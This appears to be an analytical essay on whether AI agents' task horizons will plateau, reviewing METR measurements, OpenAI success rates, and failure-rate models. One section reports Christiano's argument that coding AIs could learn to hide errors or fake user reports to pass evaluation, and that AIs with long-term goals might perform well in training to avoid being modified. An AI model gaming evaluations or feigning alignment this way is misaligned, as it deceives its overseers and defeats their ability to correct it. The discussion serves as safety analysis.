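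Paul Christiano, who answered Barak and Edelman's essay at length in the comments, made a related point about machines. A reader had asked how an AI could learn about long-term planning if its training covered only short periods. Christiano replied that language models learn by predicting the next word, about the shortest task there is, yet have a reasonable grasp of how the world changes over long periods. He expected that grasp to improve even if training tasks got no longer. This is a good explanation of where the knowledge would come from, but knowing how harbors decline is still some way from being able to choose a site and stick with it through three changes of government.

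The obvious objection to the human example is that institutions, not individual people, carry out plans across decades. The engineers who launched a probe retire, and an agency with budgets, manuals and review boards keeps the mission going. An agent that matched one engineer in every respect would therefore not match the agency. Barak and Edelman's side of the discussion has a similar principle, that a fair comparison is between whole systems rather than between one person and one AI.

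But agents can keep records and review each other's work too. Another reader of the essay argued that AI systems might even form better institutions than people do, since people exchange information slowly and have limited trust in each other. Nobody has tested that over years. Institutions also own land, sign contracts and answer to courts, which agents can't do unless the law lets them. A ceiling caused by those laws would reflect human restraint rather than a limit on what agents are able to do.

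A more awkward difference is that people get better at a job while they do it. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He repeats this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. So he thinks the gap is real and that developers will close it soon.

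### Splitting a long project into short ones

Agents may not need long horizons if long projects can be split into shorter tasks. Most of the hours in a thirty-year project go into tasks of days or weeks, such as surveying a seabed or drafting a tender. Written records connect the tasks, and every few years somebody reviews the whole project. An agent that can do three months' work could do each task, and other agents could do the reviews.

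Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tried an extreme form of this with people in the late 2010s. In its relay programming experiments, a programmer worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes and then handed it to a stranger, who had only the code and notes to go on. Teams solved some puzzles this way. But a single programmer could have solved them in one sitting, and each puzzle had a fixed answer, so the experiments don't show how well notes preserve a purpose over years.

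Written records did keep the parts consistent in the Bun port, a far larger case. But Sumner had settled the procedure before the agents started most of the work, and he changed it whenever they went wrong.

Some arithmetic shows what such a scheme depends on. Cut 40,000 hours into 80 tasks of a quarter each, and give them to an agent that succeeds at half of such tasks. The chance that all 80 succeed at the first attempt is $0.5^{80}$, which is effectively zero. Now add a reviewer that never rejects good work and misses one bad result in a hundred, and let the agent repeat whatever the reviewer rejects. On average, each part takes about two attempts. About 1% of the accepted parts are bad, so the chance that all 80 are sound is

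$$0.99^{80} \approx 45\%.$$

Review raises the project's chance of success from almost zero to nearly half, for about twice the labor. But the calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's finding that GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon suggests that this is often false. The calculation also assumes that someone can recognize a bad part within the quarter. Tests can do this for a translated file, but a reviewer in the second year of a harbor project knows little more about whether the site was a good choice than the planner did in the first.

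Barak and Edelman's discussion with Christiano applies the same idea to a software company that wants to maximize its profit ten years from now. Barak and Edelman picture its leaders choosing a strategy and turning it into simple measures, such as how fast the website loads or how many users stay. One AI proposes a feature and states which measure it will improve, while others write the code, look for bugs, release the feature to some users and evaluate the result. Each AI has its own short-term objective. The tester, for example, earns its score by finding bugs in the programmer's work.

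Christiano agreed that companies will probably build many systems that check each other, but he doubted that the work divides neatly, because many tasks draw on knowledge of code, servers and users at once and the boundaries are fuzzy. Another commenter expected separate modules to work better, since each has less to search through and long-term prediction will always be short of data.

In this picture, the humans at the top still do the long-range planning. They have to decide that loading speed is worth a year of effort and notice when it no longer is. Choosing how to split a project, and what to measure in each part, also requires judgment about the distant result. This is the most serious objection to decomposition, and executing the parts better doesn't resolve it.

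Periodic review removes some of the need to plan decades ahead. If its early steps can be undone, a fifty-year plan becomes a series of shorter plans, each made with new knowledge, and the first planner doesn't need to foresee the whole period. A port, for example, can change its terminals, cranes and shipping channels as trade changes, but it can't change its site. Breaking up a plan shortens the planning span only for choices that can be revised later, and decades-long projects tend to include a few early choices that can't be.

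Long forecasts can also be split into shorter ones. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes asking a model what it will predict at the next step, rewarding it according to the prediction it then makes, and using the real outcome only at the last step. A thirty-year forecast of harbor traffic could become thirty forecasts of one year each, which would give training a signal every year instead of once in thirty years. But until the final year, each forecast is scored against the next one, so a shared mistake about shipping could go undetected for most of the thirty years.

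### How short tasks could lead to long aims

Christiano disagreed mainly with Barak and Edelman's claim that AI could remain short-term in its aims and still be as useful as anything else. He accepted that AI's comparative advantage would probably be in short, well-defined decisions, and that deliberately building narrow systems could postpone the worst dangers significantly, "though not indefinitely". He then described how developers might end up with longer-term systems without wanting them.

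His example is an AI that writes code for a business. The business can judge the code by reading it and asking the AI to explain its choices, or by running it and watching the results, including what users say in the first hour after release. Running it is usually the better test, and becomes more valuable as the AI gets better than its reviewers. But it also rewards code that only makes the first hour look good, for instance by hiding errors or faking user reports.

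If the business discovers the trick a month later, it can label the episode as bad behavior and train on it. The AI may then learn not to tamper with the evidence, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would notice within a month. In the second case, the developer has lengthened the period the AI cares about, and each later discovery lengthens it again. Even without such training, if 95% of AI systems took short-term chances to cheat and 5% had long-term goals and behaved well for now, businesses would keep the 5%. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind under roughly the methods of the time.

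One reply was that tampering on that scale would surely leak, so companies would have to ignore a warning that had already hurt them. Christiano expected many companies to take the quick fix of retraining anyway, because it removes the visible problem and competitors would be doing it too.

He also thought that long-term aims could arise during short training. An AI that happened to have a distant goal would do well on its training tasks to keep the developer from changing it. Many different distant goals would therefore produce good scores, but only a narrow set of short-term goals would. He called the argument speculative and put the chance of this becoming a serious and stubborn problem fairly soon at about 25%. The reply was that such deception would have to arise very consistently to defeat the essay's case. Christiano agreed that inconsistency would help a lot but not that it would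 remove the danger.

These arguments are about an AI's goals, whereas a ceiling would limit its abilities. Christiano says the arguments work even if the AI is worse than people at long-term planning. An agent might care about the next thirty years and still be very bad at influencing them. But the coding example also has a consequence for ability, because a business that wants honest work has a commercial reason to track results for months after delivery and to train on what it finds. Developers would then collect feedback over longer periods even if nobody asked for a long-range planner. They would still have to wait for that feedback, so this route leads to practice over months and a few years, and reaches decades only very slowly.

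### Forecasts from November 2026

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an interview as a private citizen (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). He estimates a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development. He also argues that people could have little chance of competing with a system even if it were trained entirely inside a data center. If that is right, the delay in feedback from the outside world offers little protection. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of systems "much better than humans at almost everything" in a year.

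Such a system would not be limited to three months' work. But the one-in-three chance doesn't show how likely a plateau is, because the remaining two-in-three chance covers every other outcome, including both a two-year delay and a twenty-year standstill.

Kokotajlo is more confident, and in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) he expects superintelligence in 2027. He thinks an explosion of AI progress will more likely than not produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, the AI researcher he talks with, puts the probability of that at about 20%. Patel expected a debate but found that they agreed on a lot, including that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

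Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If agents reached quarter-long tasks in 2028, twelve years would pass before they could do everything, which is long enough to meet the ten-year condition for a ceiling regime. Those years might not be a ceiling regime, because full automation includes physical work, and agents could be planning across decades well before robots can do every job. Still, someone who accepts Erdil's date could expect something very like a ceiling without believing that any barrier exists.

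## What the measurements show so far

No published series shows the 50% time horizon leveling off. On METR's software tasks, it rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to about twelve hours in February 2026, and later doublings came faster than earlier ones. But agents do much worse on real research tasks of the same stated length, and they remain weak at work that only an expert can assess.

### From four minutes to a work week

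Most of the estimates below are METR's, as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 and the exact interval for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. METR gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on its original chart. The figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is third-hand. Faisal (2026) takes it from the technology publication The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

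| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, on a newer set of tasks |

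METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at two and a quarter hours. In January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, or one doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew 18-fold in 14 months, or one doubling every 3.4 months. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the second doubling time could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.7 months, even if the figure for o1 is exact. But even 4.7 months is shorter than the earlier doubling time of 6.3 months.

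The doubling times already mentioned, seven months since 2019 and four months more recently, fit this pattern. Faisal reports 3.6 months for the updated chart, again from The Information. Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 4 would shorten the time it takes to get from a quarter of a work year to twenty work years by only about two months.

How much the pace really increased is uncertain. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit on its horizon. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact.

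In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, she thought this was much too conservative. Astra's horizon of a work week roughly matches her 40-hour figure, though METR measured it on different tasks from those she had in mind.

### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on November 20, 2026. Its title describes the capabilities of AI models as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". They added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, because few of the original tasks were still hard enough to test the best models. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Estimates are hard to avoid, because timing a month-long task the way METR timed its short ones would mean paying several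 professionals for a month each, and some of them would fail.

The update also includes judgment tasks related to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Besides writing working code, the designer of a good evaluation has to decide which ability is worth measuring and whether a high score would mean that a model has it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

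Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if an evaluation can pass METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use, or if the two statements refer to different rounds of testing. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is harder to reconcile with a model even slightly above it. On either account, the best models are at most barely above the bar.

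A verbal rating can't be turned into a doubling time. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but it doesn't show whether the next step will take six months or six years. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

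Neither judgment task involves planning across decades. Someone can assess an evaluation or a philosophical argument today, so the models' difficulty with these tasks doesn't come from having to plan far ahead. An agent could fail at a judgment task even if it took a person only a day. The results therefore support the idea that agents lag where no program can score the work, but they provide little evidence about how far ahead agents can plan.

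### Success on real work at OpenAI

OpenAI's November 2026 report gives agents' estimated success rates on tasks that its researchers needed done. Between March and October, the rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four percentages gives a rough estimate of the corresponding time horizons. The calculation below treats tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI did not publish these horizons.

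| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task that agents could complete 50% of the time grew almost as fast on OpenAI's work as on METR's tasks. The length they could complete 80% of the time hardly grew, because success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March. If that difference is real, agents were learning to do longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

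The second row is fragile, however, because it projects success on 15-minute tasks from results on tasks of several hours. If the lower March percentage had been 14% instead of 13%, the March 80% horizon would be 9 minutes and the doubling time would be eight months. The 50% horizons require much less extrapolation.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In a separate breakdown for August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the lowest figures are for programming, supposedly what agents do best, which shows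 that being able to run and test the result doesn't by itself make a task easy.

A task counted as a success may also have needed human help. In OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, which describes agents completing tasks on their own, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

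OpenAI's researchers still find the agents valuable. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, at list prices. Researchers were also asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. An agent that fails half the time is worth a lot if someone can spot the failures. Agents could therefore do month-long work cheaply well before they succeed at it 80% of the time, but only where checking the work costs much less than redoing it.

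### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that the best-known charts badly misrepresent AI. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 times higher for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times higher for Google (roughly six hours). He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

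Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the one the company's data give directly because he adjusted the success rate upward. Some of the tasks researchers give agents are ambiguous or impossible, and sometimes the agents' tools break. He did not want to count those failures against the agents.

An adjustment like Naam's can greatly change the 80% horizon. Take the agent from the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, and suppose 15% of the tasks in some office are impossible for anyone. To reach 80% overall, the agent must succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks, which it can do only on tasks of about ten minutes. Its measured 80% horizon is then about a fifth of what it was, although its abilities haven't changed. Its 50% horizon falls much less, to about two hours and 40 minutes. How well the adjustment works depends on how accurately people can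 count the impossible tasks.

A difference in baselines also partly explains the gap. METR's task lengths are the times newcomers take, while an OpenAI researcher presumably has in mind people who know the company's code. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave gaps of roughly threefold and fourfold. If the factor is instead 5 to 18, as METR found on its own code, the remaining gap could be about twofold to eightfold.

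Another weakness on the benchmark side of the comparison is that some of Naam's higher values aren't direct measurements by METR. They rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, and on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points. The rule comes from models that METR has tested, and it may not hold for newer ones. The longest measured 80% horizon Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

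Naam argues that the 33-fold gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. This is his most important claim, since slow growth could keep long tasks out of reach for many years, whereas a low starting point would only delay them. He acknowledges that exponential growth can quickly make up for a gap of this size. It would take about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each.

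The evidence for stagnation covers four months at one company. Google has published data for only one period, so no growth rate can be calculated. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which publishes less detail. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of the company. According to Help Net Security, researchers gave agents more complex tasks as the year went on. If a four-hour task in October was harder than one in June, agents could have improved more than their success rates show. The 50% success rates at OpenAI don't show the same stagnation.

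In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the essayist Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart to argue against a critic who had cited METR's horizons and Epoch's index as evidence of very short timelines. Hanania supports Naam's argument but adds no new measurements. Newsroom America notes that people also disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's own finding that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite. Naam's comparison shows that a model with a nine-hour benchmark horizon can't necessarily finish most nine-hour office jobs, but it doesn't show that progress on those jobs is stopping.

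### What an hour of task length measures

METR expresses its horizons in the hours that tasks take humans, so the horizons can only be as accurate as those times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 have no usable measured time and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Cotra says estimates are more common among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

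METR acknowledges that its method makes tasks look shorter than they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that METR averages only the times of successful attempts, and that one success is enough for a task to count as measured. If three people give up after ten hours and a fourth finishes in six, the task counts as six hours long.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), calculates how uncertainty about human task times affects the horizons. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, every horizon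 doubles and the time between doublings stays the same.

An error of a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress at four months per doubling. It could change the date at which agents reach month-long tasks, but not whether their progress was speeding up or slowing down before then. ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could affect the trend itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and recent growth would look slower than it was. Testing for this requires data that METR has not released.

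Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, asked whether equal steps in human time are equal steps for an AI. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced this assumption with a flexible curve:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t).$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the chance that AI model $j$ succeeds at a task of length $t$, $\alpha_j$ is that model's ability, and $\beta$ is a slope that all models share. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's version is the case where $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required that it never fall as tasks get longer. They also built a version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

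Both versions of the curve were fitted to results from 26 models. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, they predicted success better than the straight line by all 12 measures of accuracy. In the fitted curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

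This changes how to read results from the GPT-4 era, when horizons were in that range, more than it changes the latest figures. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential growth. They also found that repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome more often than METR's type of model predicts. If each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So the all-or-nothing results that METR reported for GPT-5 are part of a wider pattern.

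Their most important warning is about tasks longer than those in METR's data, which went up to only about 30 hours. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Suppose each doubling of length past a work week adds twice as much difficulty as before. If agents' ability continues to rise steadily, their horizon would then double every eight months instead of every four. Progress would appear to slow on METR's chart, even though the agents were improving as fast as ever.

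That distinction may not help much if you want to know whether agents will run a harbor project. If real projects become steeply harder after three months of work, agents will stall there, whatever is happening to their underlying ability. But if only METR's test tasks become steeply harder, perhaps because good 500-hour tests are so hard to write, the slowdown is weak evidence about real projects. A flat stretch in the difficulty curve could mislead in the other direction, making agents seem about to complete years-long projects quickly.

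Outside software, the time a task takes a human may not be a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own test on video understanding, where task length was only weakly related to AI success, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. If length doesn't predict success in some profession, it makes little sense to say that agents there have a ceiling "at three months", because they might fail at some ten-minute tasks and succeed at some that take weeks.

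### How far METR's tasks resemble real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He considers its tasks contrived and its sample of human workers too small and too heavily drawn from people connected to METR. Several of his points about the tasks come from METR's original paper, as he acknowledges. A program scores every task, which rules out most work that calls for value judgments. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few limit the resources an agent may use, and few penalize it heavily for a single mistake.

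METR's ratings support him on this. It scored tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task had 3.2 of them, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. None had more than 8. METR's researchers have openly acknowledged these differences and began to address them with the judgment tasks in the November update.

Witkin concludes more than his evidence supports. Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks, which are real tasks that nobody cleaned up for a benchmark, roughly doubled or more in seven months. Agents also ported Bun, and the port passed millions of checks. So useful work has grown along with METR's horizons, even if the horizons overstate how much of it agents can do. His objection is stronger for projects in which errors are permanent, such as choosing a harbor site. An agent that breaks a program in METR's tests can often repair it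 and still succeed, so high scores there are little evidence of how agents behave when only the first attempt counts.

### Whether a ceiling would be visible by now

Even perfect data might not reveal a ceiling at this stage, because growth towards a limit can look exponential until it gets close. Let $K$ be the highest horizon agents can reach, $H_0$ the horizon now, and $T$ the doubling time when agents are still far below the limit. A common leveling curve, the logistic, gives the horizon after $t$ months as

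$$H(t) = \frac{K}{1+\left(\frac{K}{H_0}-1\right)2^{-t/T}}.$$

Suppose the ceiling is 500 hours, agents are at 40 hours now, and $T$ is four months. The next column shows growth with the same doubling time but no ceiling.

| Months from now | Horizon with no ceiling | Horizon with a ceiling at 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 | 80 hours | 74 hours |
| 8 | 160 hours | 129 hours |
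| 12 | 320 hours | 205 hours |
| 16 | 640 hours | 291 hours |
| 24 | 2,560 hours | 424 hours |

After eight months, the two cases differ by less than a quarter. They don't differ by more than a factor of two until after 16 months, and telling them apart then would require accurate measurements of horizons of several hundred hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was only twelve hours, and its 95% interval still spanned a factor of twelve. The cases are also hard to distinguish in past data, because with this ceiling, growth at the time of Opus 4.6 would have been only about 2% slower than at the start.

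Growth has not slowed so far, which is weak evidence against a ceiling at tasks lasting three months. It is better evidence against a ceiling at a day or a few days, because growth should already have slowed noticeably if the limit were that low. A ceiling could also arrive more suddenly than the logistic curve allows, for example if companies ran out of electricity, and then we could not predict it from past growth.

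The data support a conditional forecast for month-long tasks. Starting from a 50% horizon of one work week, agents need about two doublings to reach a work month and about 3.6 to reach a work quarter. If the horizon doubles every four months, they would reach a work quarter early in 2028. If it doubles every seven months, they would reach it around the end of that year. Reaching the same lengths at 80% success would take two or three more doublings. These dates apply to well-specified software tasks. On OpenAI's research tasks, the 50% horizon is, by a rough estimate, a little over two hours. If it doubled every five months, it would take more than three years to reach a work quarter.

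There is no comparable forecast for decades. Twenty work years is a thousand times a work week, so agents are ten doublings away even on the narrow measure of task length. METR can score its longest tasks as soon as an agent stops working, and the longest tasks in OpenAI's published success rates take a person a working day. None of these tests requires an agent to deal with the consequences of its choices over twenty years, so a model could pass them all and still make plans that fail decades later, such as building a harbor in a bay that silts up.

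## Whether errors and forgetting stop agents on long tasks

Failure during long runs is the easiest of the four proposed barriers to measure, because METR has released results from tens of thousands of runs on tasks of known or estimated length. If agents make fatal errors at a steady rate, an agent that is very reliable on three-month tasks can also do much longer ones. A ceiling just above three months would require errors to become more frequent as tasks get longer, and the evidence on whether they do is contradictory.

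### A half-life for agents

The simplest model comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of task length, no matter how far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon $H$. Its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

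$$p = 2^{-t/H}.$$

This is the constant failure rate from the earlier list of barriers, with $H$ in place of $\lambda$. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with even odds of finishing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The longest task that an agent completes with probability $p$ is

$$t_p = H\,\log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

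The logarithm is 0.32 for 80% success, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% success it is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate and completes quarter-long tasks (500 hours) 99% of the time. Its 50% horizon would be 69 times as long, about 34,500 hours or 17 work years, and it would finish a project of twenty work years 45% of the time. Under this assumption, an agent that is 99% reliable over a quarter could not be hopeless over a decade's work.

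An agent that completes three months' work 80% of the time needs a 50% horizon of only about 1,550 hours, or nine months' work. At that failure rate, its chance of finishing twenty work years is about one in 56 million. Such agents could be a bargain for a buyer who can check the result, but if their failure rate then stopped falling, they would remain far from completing tasks that take decades.

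The failure rate has kept falling so far. Under Ord's model, it fell by a factor of 180 in just under three years, as METR's measured horizon grew from four minutes for GPT-4 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6. Starting from a horizon of one work week, agents would need the horizon to double a little over five more times to complete three-month tasks 80% of the time, and almost ten times to complete them 99% of the time. At four months per doubling, reaching 80% would take 21 months and reaching 99% would take 39.

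The 99% figure assumes that all failures come from task length. If 2% of tasks fail for some other reason, such as an unclear instruction, an agent can't reach 99% success at any length, even if it can work for years without a fatal error.

### How well a constant rate fits

Ord compared his curve with METR's results for six agents. It fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which his curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a series of parts, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. He called the evidence suggestive and ran no formal test.

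The measured horizon at 50% success is four to six times as long as the horizon at 80%, somewhat more than the 3.1 times that a constant failure rate predicts. Kwa and colleagues also said they had too little data to measure horizons at 95% success with confidence, so nobody has measured the 99% horizons needed to claim real reliability.

A constant failure rate fits people less well than it fits agents. In METR's data, people succeeded in about half of their attempts at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed about 0.4% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human curve combines strong and weak workers, which could also produce this slower decline.

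The fit also doesn't prove that long tasks fail one step at a time. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a model that fits about as well, in which a task's length measures its difficulty, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon $H$ succeeds at a task of length $t$ with probability $H/(H+t)$. This puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, within the range that Kwa and colleagues found, without assuming that errors accumulate. An agent that was 99% reliable on three-month tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 25 work years, so under both models it would be far from its limit.

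### When the failure rate changes with length

To let the failure rate rise or fall during a task, statisticians use a Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number, $k$:

$$p = 2^{-(t/H)^k}.$$

With $k$ = 1, this is Ord's model. When $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into the task. At $k$ = 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the distance covered doubles. When $k$ is above 1, the rate rises, as it does in a machine that wears out. Each doubling of distance doubles the rate at $k$ = 2 and quadruples it at $k$ = 3.

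The table gives the 50% horizon of an agent that completes 500-hour tasks 80% or 99% of the time.

| $k$ | 50% horizon, given 80% success on a quarter's work | 50% horizon, given 99% success on a quarter's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3,300 hours (1.7 work years) | 580,000 hours (290 work years) |
| 1 | 1,550 hours (0.8 work years) | 34,500 hours (17 work years) |
| 2 | 880 hours (0.4 work years) | 4,150 hours (2 work years) |
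| 3 | 730 hours (0.4 work years) | 2,050 hours (1 work year) |

Even if the failure rate quadruples each time the time worked doubles, an agent with a 99% chance of working for three months without failing has even odds of lasting a full work year. Agents would therefore level off just above three months only if they failed fairly often at three months or if their failure rate climbed very steeply after that.

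In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate during a task. Weibull curves fitted to METR's data had given a shape parameter $k$ significantly below 1 for every model, which means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Ord put the typical $k$ at about 0.6 and saw little change in it over the years, although the overall failure rate had fallen enormously. For people, $k$ was about 0.37.

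A lower $k$ means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of eight hours. On an 80-hour task, the person would succeed about 20% of the time and the agent about 6%. On a 48-minute task, the person would succeed 74% of the time and the agent 84%. If these values of $k$ hold, an agent that matches people at its 50% horizon will still succeed less often than they do on the longest projects.

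These estimates are less certain than they look. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Ord concluded that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain". He was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5. It had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so he expected its $k$ to be close to the human value, but the estimate was similar to those for other models.

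### Why a mixture of tasks can mislead

A failure rate can also appear to fall over time when it is constant on each task, as Ord warned in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but half the tasks are easy for it, with a horizon of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a horizon of one hour. Most of the hard tasks fail early, so the runs that remain are mostly easy ones, and the overall failure rate falls.

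| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Constant-rate prediction from the 4-hour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 45% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% | 4% |

Nearly all the longer tasks that the agent completes are easy ones, so the average alone makes the agent seem to become safer as it goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem affects every such analysis of METR's curves. A fitted $k$ of 0.6 shows only that the true value within a task is 0.6 or more. The failure rate could be constant or rising, and more data of the same kind could not show which.

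Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at an eight-hour task as in one attempt at a 16-hour task of the same kind. On a graph of success probability against task length, the curve for two successes is then the curve for one success shifted by one doubling of task length. In a Weibull model with shape parameter $k$, the shift is $1/k$ doublings. A shift of less than one doubling suggests that the failure rate rises during the task.

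Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data sets. The main analyses found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. The results suggested a rising rate for all five of the strongest models in the older set, and for three of the five strong models in the newer set that Zhao could test by comparing runs started at different times. Typical estimates of $k$ for strong models were about 2.6 in the older set and 1.9 in the newer.

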